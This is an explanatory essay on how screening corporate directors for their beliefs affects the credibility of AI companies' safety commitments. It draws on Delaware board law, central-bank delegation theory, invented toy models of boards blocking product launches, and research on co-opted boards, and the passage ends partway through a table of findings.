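# How ideological screening of corporate directors affects the credibility of safety commitments

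## Boards, safety commitments and the screening of directors

Ideological screening of corporate directors is the practice of choosing or rejecting board members for their beliefs about the company's purpose or risks, rather than for their skills or financial ties. The practice is older than artificial intelligence. A religious hospital, for example, may fill its board from one church. Screening matters more in AI because the companies that build the most capable systems have promised to test, delay or withhold dangerous ones, and they cite their boards as a reason to believe those promises. How much assurance a board provides depends partly on who its directors are and what they believe.

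Most of the recent evidence comes from four companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a conventional corporation whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June 2026.

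### What a board can do

Anthropic is a Delaware company, like many large American companies, and Delaware's rules are a fair guide to how boards work elsewhere in the country. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, the board sets long-term plans, hires and fires the executives, and needs shareholders' consent for some major transactions. So a board that thinks a product is too dangerous to release can order the chief executive to hold it back, and can replace one who refuses.

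That power belongs to the board as a body. By default, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, five can meet and three of the five can carry a motion. A board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee, which may have only one member. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, is a committee of the Foundation's board. Anyone who picks directors for their beliefs therefore has to consider how many votes those directors will hold, because one convinced director among nine can argue and ask difficult questions but cannot block a decision alone.

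A single director's one strong right is to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) describes this right as broader than shareholders'. Most of the time, though, directors read what executives send them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. *The Delaware Way* tells directors to read such reports critically, but it also says they need only the information material to the decision, so a board can comply fully with the law and still know rather little.

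Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any or all of them without giving a reason. There are two exceptions. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders by default need a cause to remove one early. If a company's charter gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how investors in start-ups routinely insist on board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers. Anthropic used the same device for another purpose. A special class of its shares belongs to a trust without a financial stake, and that trust now controls the board, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

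### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary company must seek its long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider anyone else's interests only as a means to that end. A Delaware judge restated this duty in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). In practice, the duty mostly doesn't prevent a board from accepting a costly delay on safety grounds. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. A board that delays a product can cite the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to the company's reputation, and a court will very probably let the decision stand.

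The rule constrains directors more when someone offers to buy the company. Directors selling control of an ordinary company must seek the best price they can reasonably get. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. In his view, even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

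OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires such a company to name at least one specific benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman.

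The balancing duty constrains directors less than its name suggests. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries as such, so a member of the public cannot sue Anthropic's board for neglecting humanity. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

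The 2026 case involved MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. It was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three directors approved the deal without one. Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit and held that the duty to get the best price does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation in the way it binds other directors. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) warns against reading too much into the ruling, since the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and a higher court may disagree. Still, directors plainly have wide discretion, which can protect a board that puts caution ahead of revenue as well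 as one that decides humanity benefits most from a quick release. Shareholders can also leave the form more easily since 2020, when, as Gibson Dunn noted, Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority vote to turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary one.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and the official who can sue them over it is usually a state attorney general. Members elect the board at some nonprofits, but at many others the directors choose their own successors. A nonprofit board can halt a product without having to argue about financial returns. It also has no owners to answer to, which matters when other people dispute its decisions.

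Under all three forms, then, the law gives directors wide discretion over the most important decision here, whether to release a particular system on a particular date. It allows them to be cautious but almost never requires it, so their choices depend on what they know, what they want and whom they trust.

### A promise that is cheap to make

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to test, limit, delay or stop an AI system under stated conditions. A company might typically promise to test whether a new model gives a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon before releasing it, and if it does, to hold the model back until its safeguards work.

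Publishing the promise costs the company almost nothing, because no such model exists yet, and it pleases regulators, customers and researchers the company hopes to hire. Suppose that two years later the model exists, the test result is bad, and a rival is about to launch. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a delay would cost $1.5 billion in sales and breaking the promise would cost $500 million in fines and lost trust. Executives who care only about money will break the promise, since that saves $1 billion. Outsiders can work this out in advance, so they have reason to doubt the promise when it is published. Its credibility is the probability they should assign to the company keeping it when doing so is costly.

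Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, also told ABC News that the "real test" of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit gets in the way of profit. She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their models' guardrails as competition grew from Chinese models with fewer guardrails. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

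A promise is more likely to fail through interpretation than through open breach. In the example above, somebody has to decide what "substantial help" and "work" mean, and an executive under pressure can conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the help was not substantial. Because safety is harder to measure than profit, who interprets the promise matters about as much as its wording. If the executives see more to gain from breaking the promise than from keeping it, one remedy is to give the final decision to board members who weigh profit and safety differently.

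### Independence, expertise, belief and loyalty

When a company calls a director independent, it usually means that the director has none of the employment, business or family ties to the company that stock exchange rules or courts treat as compromising. People often take the word to also cover the expertise to follow a safety evaluation, beliefs about the company's purpose and the danger of its products, and freedom from loyalty to a particular founder or chief executive. A person can have any of these properties without the others.

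Under Delaware law, whether a director is disinterested depends on material interests and material relationships, meaning a personal benefit or a family, financial, professional or similar tie that could be expected to impair the director's objectivity. The definition does not mention the director's beliefs. The Delaware Code also provides that nomination by someone with a stake in a transaction is not in itself evidence that a director is not disinterested.

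Suppose a listed AI company has a vacant board seat, and the chief executive proposes Agnes Rourke, a retired epidemiologist. She owns no shares and has never worked for the company or sold it anything, so she counts as independent. She spent thirty years deciding when to halt vaccine trials, which is useful experience, but she could not tell a careful evaluation of an AI model from a sloppy one. She believes advanced AI could kill a great many people and has said so in newspapers. She also admires the chief executive, whose early essays persuaded her of the danger, and he is the only person in the industry she would trust with the technology.

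Rourke is an excellent director if the chief executive wants to delay a release and the investors don't. If he wants to go ahead despite bad test results, she will probably assume he knows something she doesn't. Her belief in the danger is sincere, but it doesn't help in the case where the company's safety promise depends on it. Another candidate, who was the company's finance chief until last year, fails the independence test because he worked there so recently. He thinks the talk of catastrophe is overblown, and he can't stand the chief executive. He would vote to dismiss him over a bad quarter, but never over a dangerous model.

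### How companies screen for belief

Screening can be open or tacit. Delaware companies may write qualifications for directors into their charter or bylaws, so a company could, for example, openly require every director to affirm its mission. Screening is tacit when a founder sounds out candidates privately, or a nominating committee considers only people it already knows, and the board ends up thinking alike without any published criterion. Outsiders can take open screening into account when they judge a company's promise, but they can only guess at tacit screening from who sits on the board. That is weak evidence, because people join boards for many reasons.

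It also matters whether a company selects directors for holding a belief or excludes them for holding one. If ten candidates' views on AI risk run evenly from dismissive to alarmed, a company that excludes the two most dismissive can still choose among eight people with quite different views, while a company that selects the two most alarmed gets a board that agrees about the risk. Both companies have screened in favor of caution, but the second has screened much more heavily. The same is true in the other direction, when a founder who wants speed turns away anyone inclined to slow down.

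People who favour choosing directors already convinced of the risk argue that only conviction could now lead a director to hold back a finished product. A director who votes to do so faces angry investors and staff, perhaps a lawsuit, and the likelihood that nobody will ever learn whether the danger was real. The law, as described above, does not compel directors to cast that vote. On this view, a competent, independent director with no particular opinion about the risk has every reason to find the evidence inconclusive and let the release go ahead.

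One objection to a board whose directors share a strong belief is that it will judge badly, because its members may read every ambiguous result as confirming what they already think. Kreps complained to ABC News of "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people really think that what they do is for the good of humanity, and her complaint fits enthusiasts for building AI at least as well as it fits those who fear it. Another objection is that nobody has reason to obey such a board. A handful of people whom the public did not elect, and whom the shareholders may not have chosen either, would be deciding matters of enormous consequence on the basis of their shared belief. After OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter that, as Fan and Nguyen recount, accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our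 mission and employees". The signatories wanted Altman back and had an assurance of jobs at Microsoft, so the letter is poor evidence about the directors' judgement, but it is good evidence that a board can lose the consent of the people it governs.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The first is about whether a director is willing to stop, and the second is about whether the director will know when to stop and whether anyone will comply. Someone could accept both and conclude that conviction is necessary but far from sufficient.

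### From a director's belief to a kept promise

Go back to the promise about biological weapons. For the board to make the company keep it, five things have to work:

1. Choice: whoever fills the seats has to pick people who would want to keep the promise when it is expensive.
2. Information: those people have to learn that the model did badly on the test, ideally before the launch date is fixed in everyone's mind.
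3. Monitoring: they have to question what the executives tell them about the result, including from executives they like and agree with.
4. Enforcement: when they decide to hold the model back, the decision has to stick, even if the chief executive, the investors or the staff resist.
5. Persistence: they, and the directors who replace them, have to go on caring years after the company made the promise.

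Screening for belief directly affects the first of these, the choice of directors. If, for illustration, each of the five parts works four times in five, independently of the others, the promise holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about one time in three. Perfecting the choice of directors alone would raise this only to 0.8⁴, or about two in five. The parts surely aren't independent, however, and the dependence could help or hurt. Directors who fear the technology may demand the test results sooner and argue harder over them, which would make the other parts more likely to work, but directors chosen because they share the chief executive's outlook may not think to ask for them.

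## How choosing directors for their beliefs can make a promise credible

In the 1980s, economists explained how a promise can be made believable by handing the decision to someone less tempted to break it. They were writing about central banks, which are tempted to break promises of low inflation in the same way that companies are tempted to break safety promises. Other economists then criticized the idea, and most of the debate applies to company boards.

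### Appointing someone stricter than yourself

Workers and employers sign wage contracts that last a year or more, and they base the wages on the inflation they expect. Once they have signed, a government can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected, because this makes labour cheaper. Workers and employers expect the government to do this, so they agree on higher wages from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A government may sincerely promise zero inflation in January, but nobody believes it because the government will have a good reason to break the promise by June.

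Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out the standard model in two lines:

y = α(π − πᵉ)

Loss = π² + λ(y − ȳ)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, y is how far output stands above its normal level, and ȳ is how far above normal the government would like it to be. The number α measures how strongly surprise inflation raises output, and λ measures how much the government cares about output relative to inflation. The government chooses π after people have formed their expectations, but they foresee its choice, so π and πᵉ end up equal. Inflation then settles at

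π = λαȳ

and economists call this amount the inflation bias. Suppose α and λ are both 1 and the government would like output 2% above normal. Inflation is then 2%, and output is exactly normal, as it would have been with no inflation at all.

The λ in that formula is the policymaker's, which can differ from the government's. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. With a banker whose λ is 0.25, inflation in the example falls from 2% to 0.5%. No rule binds this banker, but people believe he will keep inflation low because they know he wants to. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, which Rogoff presented in 1986, explains that legislators will complain that the banker is keeping interest rates too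 high, and will sincerely want more inflation at that point. They will reappoint him anyway, because his presence lowers expectations of next year's inflation.

It might seem that the best banker would care about nothing except inflation. In the example he would bring the bias down to zero. But economies also suffer shocks, and a banker with no concern for output lets every recession run its course. Add shocks to the example that typically move output by 2 points either way. If the government sets policy itself, its average loss is 10. A banker who cares only about inflation brings this down to 8. The best possible banker has a λ of about 0.31, roughly a third of the government's, and brings it down to about 6.9. (A perfectly kept rule that also allowed for shocks would achieve 6.)

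Whatever the particular numbers, the best appointee lies somewhere between a banker who shares the government's views exactly and one who cares only about inflation. Making the first slightly stricter cuts the inflation bias and hardly worsens the response to recessions. If the second cared a little about output, every recession would be milder and inflation would hardly rise. The best appointee therefore places what Rogoff calls a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. He illustrates the danger of going further with a country preparing for war that needs inflation to reduce the real value of its debts, but whose central banker refuses to allow it.

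If an AI company filled its board with directors who would vote against releasing any new model, outsiders could believe its promise of caution. But those directors would vote against a new model even if it repaired a serious security flaw in the current one, which millions of people already use.

Rogoff's reason for appointing a strict central banker rather than relying on a written rule was that nobody can foresee every kind of shock. If the rule has a vague exception for emergencies, the government will abuse it, and if the rule lists every emergency, only the government will know enough to check whether it has complied. An AI company's promise to hold back a model that gives "substantial help" with biological weapons has both problems. Economists later disagreed about how much a good rule can replace a strict person. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks,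 and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, in a simple version of the problem, an ordinary banker with a suitably low inflation target does better than a strict one, because he removes the bias toward inflation without neglecting recessions. Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* answers that a strict banker can still help when nobody can write instructions for every contingency. AI companies are surely in that position, since they don't know what their next model will be able to do.

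A government gains by its own standards from appointing a strict central banker, because wage-setters respond to the appointment at once. But an AI company's executives gain from a strict director only if somebody rewards them for being believable. For example, customers might pay more, researchers might join, or regulators might leave the company alone. Without such rewards, executives who care only about money would rather have a board that agrees with them.

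### Undoing the appointment

McCallum made two objections to this literature in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). His first was that nothing forces a central bank to give in to the temptation. It can see that surprise inflation gains nothing on average and choose not to create any. Executives who understand why people doubt their promise could likewise keep it, and some probably would. But outsiders need a reason to expect this, and the usual reason, the company's reputation, can be fragile. Rogoff points out that in many models of reputation, people may trust the promise-maker as long as it keeps its word, or they may never trust it, and the models don't determine which.

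The second and more damaging objection is that a government that can appoint a strict central banker can also dismiss him, or change his instructions, once people have signed their contracts. The temptation to break the promise has moved from the bank to the government, and contracts between the two, in McCallum's words, "merely relocate it". The same objection applies to company boards, because holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove directors without giving a reason. If outsiders expect shareholders to do this the first time the board stops a profitable launch, the directors' convictions do not make the promise more credible.

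Rogoff took seriously the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" for the government, but replied that legislatures are slow. Reversing a central bank takes hearings, debates and votes, and those who benefit from its policy have good reason to drag these out. He conceded that nobody would bother to stall if the legislature were unanimous. By the same reasoning, a board is safer from being overruled when its shareholders disagree. Where a founder holds most of the votes, as at Meta, the other shareholders can't stall a decision to overrule the board.

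In 1997 Jensen put the cost of going back on the arrangement into the model itself. In his version, as Rotondi retells it, the government announces a penalty that the central banker will suffer for inflation. After people have formed their expectations, the government can change the penalty, at a cost to itself that rises with the square of the change. The number φ measures how heavily that cost weighs on the government. Inflation then comes out at

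π = λαȳ / (1 + φΛ²), where Λ = 1 + λα².

In the earlier example, Λ is 2 and inflation without delegation is 2%. Inflation falls to 0.4% if φ is 1, and to about 0.05% if φ is 10. Delegation therefore helps, and more so when it is harder to undo. But Jensen read the result pessimistically, because full credibility, with zero inflation, requires φ to be infinite, which is impossible.

He also found that delegation can weaken a government's reason to keep its promise when it faces the same choice every year and people punish a broken promise by expecting the worst for one year. Without delegation, the government in the example keeps its promise of zero inflation if it values next year at least half as much as this one. With delegation and a φ of 1, it has to value next year at least 83% as much. Delegation makes the punishment milder, because the half-independent banker still holds inflation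 down after the government has lost people's trust. A company with a moderately strong board might be in a similar position, since customers who catch it breaking one promise could still count on the board for some protection. This seems a fairly remote worry for AI companies at present, but it means a board can partly replace a company's concern for its reputation instead of adding to it.

Jensen was challenging Persson and Tabellini's reply to McCallum. According to Rotondi, they said that the arrangement has to be hard to change only during the life of existing contracts. For a board, that would mean only while the temptation to launch lasts, which may be a few months. Rotondi thinks Jensen is too gloomy, because the central banker also has a reputation to protect. If he announces a target and wants people to keep believing him, he has his own reason to meet it, so the arrangement has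 to be fairly hard to undo but not prohibitively so. Directors who have spent years publicly warning about AI are in much the same position, because they would look foolish if they approved a dangerous model.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) attribute the difficulty of renegotiation to political institutions that slow it down, reduce what the government can gain from it or rule it out. They give the European Central Bank as an example. Another way to slow renegotiation is to add an intermediate body. For instance, *Institutions for Monetary Stability* contains a proposal for politicians to choose a board of trustees for the central bank, which would put them one step further from its decisions. Anthropic's trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, adds a similar layer.

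*Why Do Institutions Matter* (Lohmann 2003) gives the most useful account for boards. Lohmann objects that Rogoff in effect treated the penalty for overriding a central bank as infinite, while others treated it as zero, although governments plainly interfere with central banks some of the time. In her theory the penalty comes from an audience, meaning people who notice when a government breaks an arrangement and can punish it. Voters can remove the government, and investors can move their money abroad. A government that fires a central banker for refusing an order can't pretend there was a misunderstanding, and the dismissal tends to make front-page news. Hardly anybody notices when a government misses a target for the money supply, because few voters know what the money supply is.

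If she is right, executives who want to bypass a board will avoid firing anyone. The public would notice if an AI company dismissed three directors the week before a launch, but probably not if its staff changed the definition of "substantial help" in a test of biological knowledge. A board that wants its decisions to be followed therefore needs an audience that follows such details, or at least a director prepared to explain them in public.

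Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, studies appointees with even less protection than directors. Presidents can dismiss their foreign and defence ministers at any time, so the ministers' influence, he says, needs explaining. In his model a minister has two separate traits, a bias towards or against using force and a degree of loyalty to the leader. A disloyal minister may publicly criticise a decision she opposes, and the leader listens to her private advice partly to avoid that. Agnes Rourke, the invented candidate who feared AI but revered the chief executive, is an epidemiologist with the right bias but too much loyalty. The chief executive knows she would never criticise him in the newspapers, so he can overrule her without consequence.

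Leaders appear to understand the trade-off. Malis studied ministers in 58 countries between 1963 and 2021 and found that leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as those from hawkish parties to pick ministers from another party or from none. Dovish leaders have the most to gain from looking tough. Leaders of both kinds were less likely to pick such ministers as re-election approached. The evidence is only descriptive, but it fits the idea that leaders pick these ministers to gain credibility when they lack it, and pick fewer of them when criticism would hurt most.

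### A model of a board that can block a launch

A toy model helps to show how strict beliefs and the cost of overriding them fit together. It doesn't come from the central-bank literature, and all its numbers are invented. An AI company has a finished system. Launching it brings a benefit B. With probability p, it also causes a harm H, most of which falls on people outside the company. Whoever decides gives that harm a weight w. A director blocks the launch when

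w × p × H > B.

Suppose H is 100 and B is 10, measured in the same unit. The executives have a w of 0.2 because they count only the fifth of the harm that they would bear through lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. A director with a w of 1 counts all of the harm, and one with a w of 5 counts it five times.

| Who decides | Weight on harm (w) | Stops the launch when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 0.2 | 0.5 |
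| Director who counts harm in full | 1 | 0.1 |
| Very strict director | 5 | 0.02 |

If the tests showed a danger of 0.3, the executives would launch and both directors would block the launch. If they showed a danger of 0.05, only the very strict director would block it. She would be too strict, like the central banker who ignores recessions, because she would give up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected harm of 5.

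So far nobody can overrule the board. If executives, investors or staff can reverse its decision or replace it, what they lose by doing so is the override loss. In this example, the override loss is 6 and falls on the executives, who value a launch at 10 − 20p. They will override a block whenever the launch is worth more than 6 to them, which means whenever the danger, p, is below 0.2. When p is 0.3, the launch is worth only 4 to them, so they accept the block. When p is 0.15, it is worth 7, so they push the launch through, although a director who counts the harm in full is right to object.

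A block therefore holds only when p is above 0.2, however strict the director is. A director with a w of 0.5, who counts half the harm, would block every launch with p above 0.2. A stricter director would add only blocks that the executives override. In general, a block holds when p is above (B − C) / (wₑH), where C is the override cost and wₑ is the weight the executives put on harm.

| Override cost | A block holds when p is above | Strictest director whose blocks all hold (w) |
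|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 9.6 | 0.02 | 5 |

With no override cost, a director's blocks all hold only if she agrees with the executives. Once there is an override cost, a little screening helps a lot. At a cost of 6, replacing a director who shares the executives' view with a moderately cautious one stops all launches with a danger between 0.2 and 0.5. Stricter screening than that adds nothing unless the override cost also rises. Likewise, raising the override cost from 6 to 8 while keeping the director with a w of 0.5 would change nothing, because she wouldn't block the additional launches on which a block would then hold.

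A finite penalty for overriding the board is better than an infinite one, at least if the board may be too strict. With a penalty of 8, executives override the very strict director whenever the danger is below 0.1, and those are the launches that a director who counts harm in full would have approved. The option to override therefore protects the company from a fanatic. But the penalty shrinks with use. If a board blocks every launch and is overridden every time, newspapers will probably stop reporting it, and the next override will then carry a smaller penalty.

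The override cost can also be negative, because staff and investors who side with the executives may reward them for defying the board, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. In the model, with an override cost of −2, executives would override any block when the danger is below 0.6, even though they would otherwise stop on their own when it is above 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies to the promise about biological weapons. Executives could save $1 billion by breaking it. If overriding the board would cost them more than that, counting lost staff, lost customers and trouble with regulators, they will keep the promise whether or not they share the board's fears.

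### What a board's decision tells outsiders

How much people lose by defying a board depends partly on whether its decision persuades anyone. An investor who hears that a board has stopped a launch wants to know whether the system is dangerous or the board would have stopped almost any launch.

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert analysed a closely related question, how a rational leader should use advice that may be wrong. He found that it can be rational to listen to advisers who lean towards the leader's own view, even when their advice is no easier to get and their bias has no value in itself. Myers (1998) explains why in *When biased advice is a good thing*. When a biased adviser recommends against his own leaning, he gives the leader a warning that a neutral adviser could not. For example, if a general who usually favours war advises against one, the president should reconsider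 it.

Boards work the same way. Imagine 1,000 proposed launches, 200 dangerous and 800 safe. A cautious board stops 90% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones. A board that favours speed stops 30% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Cautious board | Pro-speed board |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous launches stopped | 180 | 60 |
| Safe launches stopped | 320 | 16 |
| Chance of danger after a stop | 36% | 79% |
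| Dangerous launches approved | 20 | 140 |
| Safe launches approved | 480 | 784 |
| Chance of danger after approval | 4% | 15% |

Before either board decides, outsiders put the chance of danger at 20%. Approval by the cautious board lowers that to 4%, while approval by the pro-speed board lowers it only to 15%, so the cautious board's approval is much more reassuring. A stop by the pro-speed board makes danger almost certain, but after a stop by the cautious board the system is still more likely safe than not. A board that stopped every launch would leave outsiders' estimate unchanged at 20%.

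The percentages are consistent with two boards that interpret the same test results equally well and differ only in how much evidence of danger they require before rejecting a system. The cautious board approves 120 fewer dangerous systems, but also 304 fewer safe ones. Counting the lost benefit of all 424 launches, its extra caution is worthwhile if a dangerous system does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a launch does good. In the blocking model the ratio is 10, so the cautious board is clearly better there, provided its decisions hold.

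That proviso is harder to meet with a cautious board, which needs more protection against being overruled than a pro-speed board does. Suppose the executives have no test results of their own and learn about the danger only from the board's decision. They would stop the launch voluntarily if they put the danger above 50%. When a pro-speed board rejects the launch, they put the danger at 79% and comply without pressure. When a cautious board rejects it, they put the danger at only 36%. The launch is then still worth 2.8 to them, so they will override the board unless doing so would lose them more than that. Investors and staff can make the same calculation, and some of them will conclude that the cautious board is raising a false alarm.

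A leader with full authority will ignore an adviser whose views are too far from her own. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models a policy maker who favours a project and consults an expert who knows its true value. For example, the project's value might be equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and the policy maker might add 4 to it because she likes the idea. An expert who subtracts 5 will advise against any project worth less than 5. Such projects are worth −2.5 on average, so after his "no" she still expects 1.5 and goes ahead. If he subtracted only 1, his "no" would lower her expectation to −0.5, and she would drop the project. If she only wants information, her best adviser in this model is one who shares her view exactly.

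But Letterie and Swank also consider the case where a sceptical parliament decides whether the project goes ahead. The leader then does better with an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, because that adviser's approval will convince it. This is a plausible reason for AI companies to cite the cautious people on their boards. The public and regulators are more worried about AI than the executives are, so a worried director's approval reassures them more than an enthusiast's. Executives who choose such a director get less of the information they want for themselves, or have to forgo some launches. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) adds competence to the trade-off. A leader can consult an adviser who shares her politics, one who is better informed but more biased, or both, and she may drop the like-minded adviser to keep the better-informed one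 truthful.

Outsiders can draw these conclusions only if they know what kind of board the company has. If they think the cautious and the pro-speed board equally likely, an approval lowers their estimate of the chance of danger to 11%. A company with the cautious board then loses nearly half the reassurance it could have offered, which is a drawback of screening directors tacitly. The economist Canzoneri made the same objection to Rogoff, arguing that the public can never be sure what a central banker wants. Rogoff replied that the public doesn't have to be sure, as long as it can sort candidates into groups that are more or less likely to be strict, and that it can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. That seems right for directors, too. Giving up a well-paid job over a safety dispute is better evidence of a candidate's beliefs than signing an open letter.

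### Disagreement about the danger itself

The blocking model assumes that everybody agrees on p and that people differ only in how much they care about harm. In practice, people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how likely it is to go wrong. A director who would block at a measured danger of 0.02 may give harm a weight of five, or she may give it a weight of one and think the tests understate the danger by a factor of five. She would vote the same way in both cases, so outsiders can't tell from her votes which explanation is right.

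The difference matters a lot when the board tries to enforce a block on a launch. Suppose the director puts the probability of harm at 0.3 and the chief executive sincerely puts it at 0.03. If they agreed on 0.3, a launch would be worth 4 to him, and an override cost of 6 would deter him. At 0.03 the launch is worth 9.4 to him, so he overrides. Making him care more about other people wouldn't stop him. Even if he counted the harm in full, he would value the launch at 7 and still override, believing that it would do more good than harm. To deter a sincere optimist, the override cost has to be close to the whole benefit of the launch.

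The strictest candidates are also less clearly the best ones. If ten candidates' estimates of the danger scatter around the truth, the two highest are probably too high, so a company that picks those two candidates is selecting partly for error. A founder who picks the two most relaxed candidates probably gets estimates that are too low. But evidence can narrow a disagreement about p in a way that it can't narrow one about w. A director who fears the system because the tests are crude may change her mind when the tests improve, and an open-minded chief executive may change his.

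Inflation figures come out every month, so people soon learn whether a central banker is as strict as he claimed, and the banker learns whether he judged the economy correctly. But if an AI company's board stops a system, usually nobody finds out whether the system would have done harm. Boards will therefore build a reputation slowly, and directors who are wrong about p can stay wrong for years.

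If another company is about to launch an equally dangerous system, blocking the launch prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents half, a director who counts harm in full would block only when the danger exceeds 0.2, instead of 0.1. Her critics would object, with some justification, that she was giving up the whole benefit of the launch to prevent only half the harm. The model also assumes a single director making a single decision, whereas a real board votes and can deadlock.

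Finally, in the model, the director automatically sees the test results. Real directors get most of what they know from the executives they may have to overrule, and an executive who expects a director to block a launch has a reason to tell her less.

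## How directors who agree with the chief executive monitor and learn

A chief executive has less reason to hide bad news from directors who share his outlook, but those directors also have less reason to question him. There are too few large AI companies to measure either effect, so the evidence comes from thousands of ordinary American companies, where researchers have mostly used appointment dates and political donations to identify directors close to the chief executive.

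### The limits of formal independence

The usual remedy for a board that is too close to management is to add independent directors. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) tested this remedy at large American companies over a long period. Bhagat and Black measured independence as the fraction of independent directors minus the fraction of insiders, such as the company's own executives. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, but they found no sign that this helped. Companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest.

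If struggling companies add independent directors, independence can look harmful even when it isn't, just as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, tried to remove this distortion using data on 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003. Independence appeared to hurt performance when they simply compared companies, but to help when they tracked each company over time. Once they allowed for both past performance and lasting differences between companies, they found no statistically significant relation. Their method uses each company's history in place of an experiment, and they say a natural experiment would be better.

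In 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq responded to a wave of corporate scandals by requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Some companies complied without replacing anybody, because enough of their existing directors met the new definition of independence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes the clean evidence on such rules as "limited and contested".

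Independent directors may also know too little about the business. Wintoki and colleagues cite research by Renée Adams, who found that financial firms that needed government bailouts in the crisis of 2008 and 2009 had more independent boards than those that didn't. She suggested that most of their independent directors lacked experience of the industry. An AI company's independent directors could likewise lack the experience to understand a safety evaluation.

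These findings don't prove that independence is useless, since a company's performance depends on much besides its board. In a survey of the field, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest interpreting the results of many of these studies as reflecting both how companies select directors and what the directors then do. If so, it makes sense to look at who selected the directors.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

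In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They reason that chief executives influence the choice of new directors, and that these directors, including those who count as independent, then feel some allegiance to the chief executive. They measure co-option as the share of the board's directors who are co-opted, from 0 to 1.

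The study's sample covers large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted, and only about a third were independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office. The study measures what happens when co-option rises by one standard deviation, which is 0.32, or about three seats on a board of ten.

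| Outcome | Change when co-option rises by 0.32 |
|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal | Weaker by almost two-thirds |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, though the evidence is thin |
| Investment in physical assets | 3% higher |

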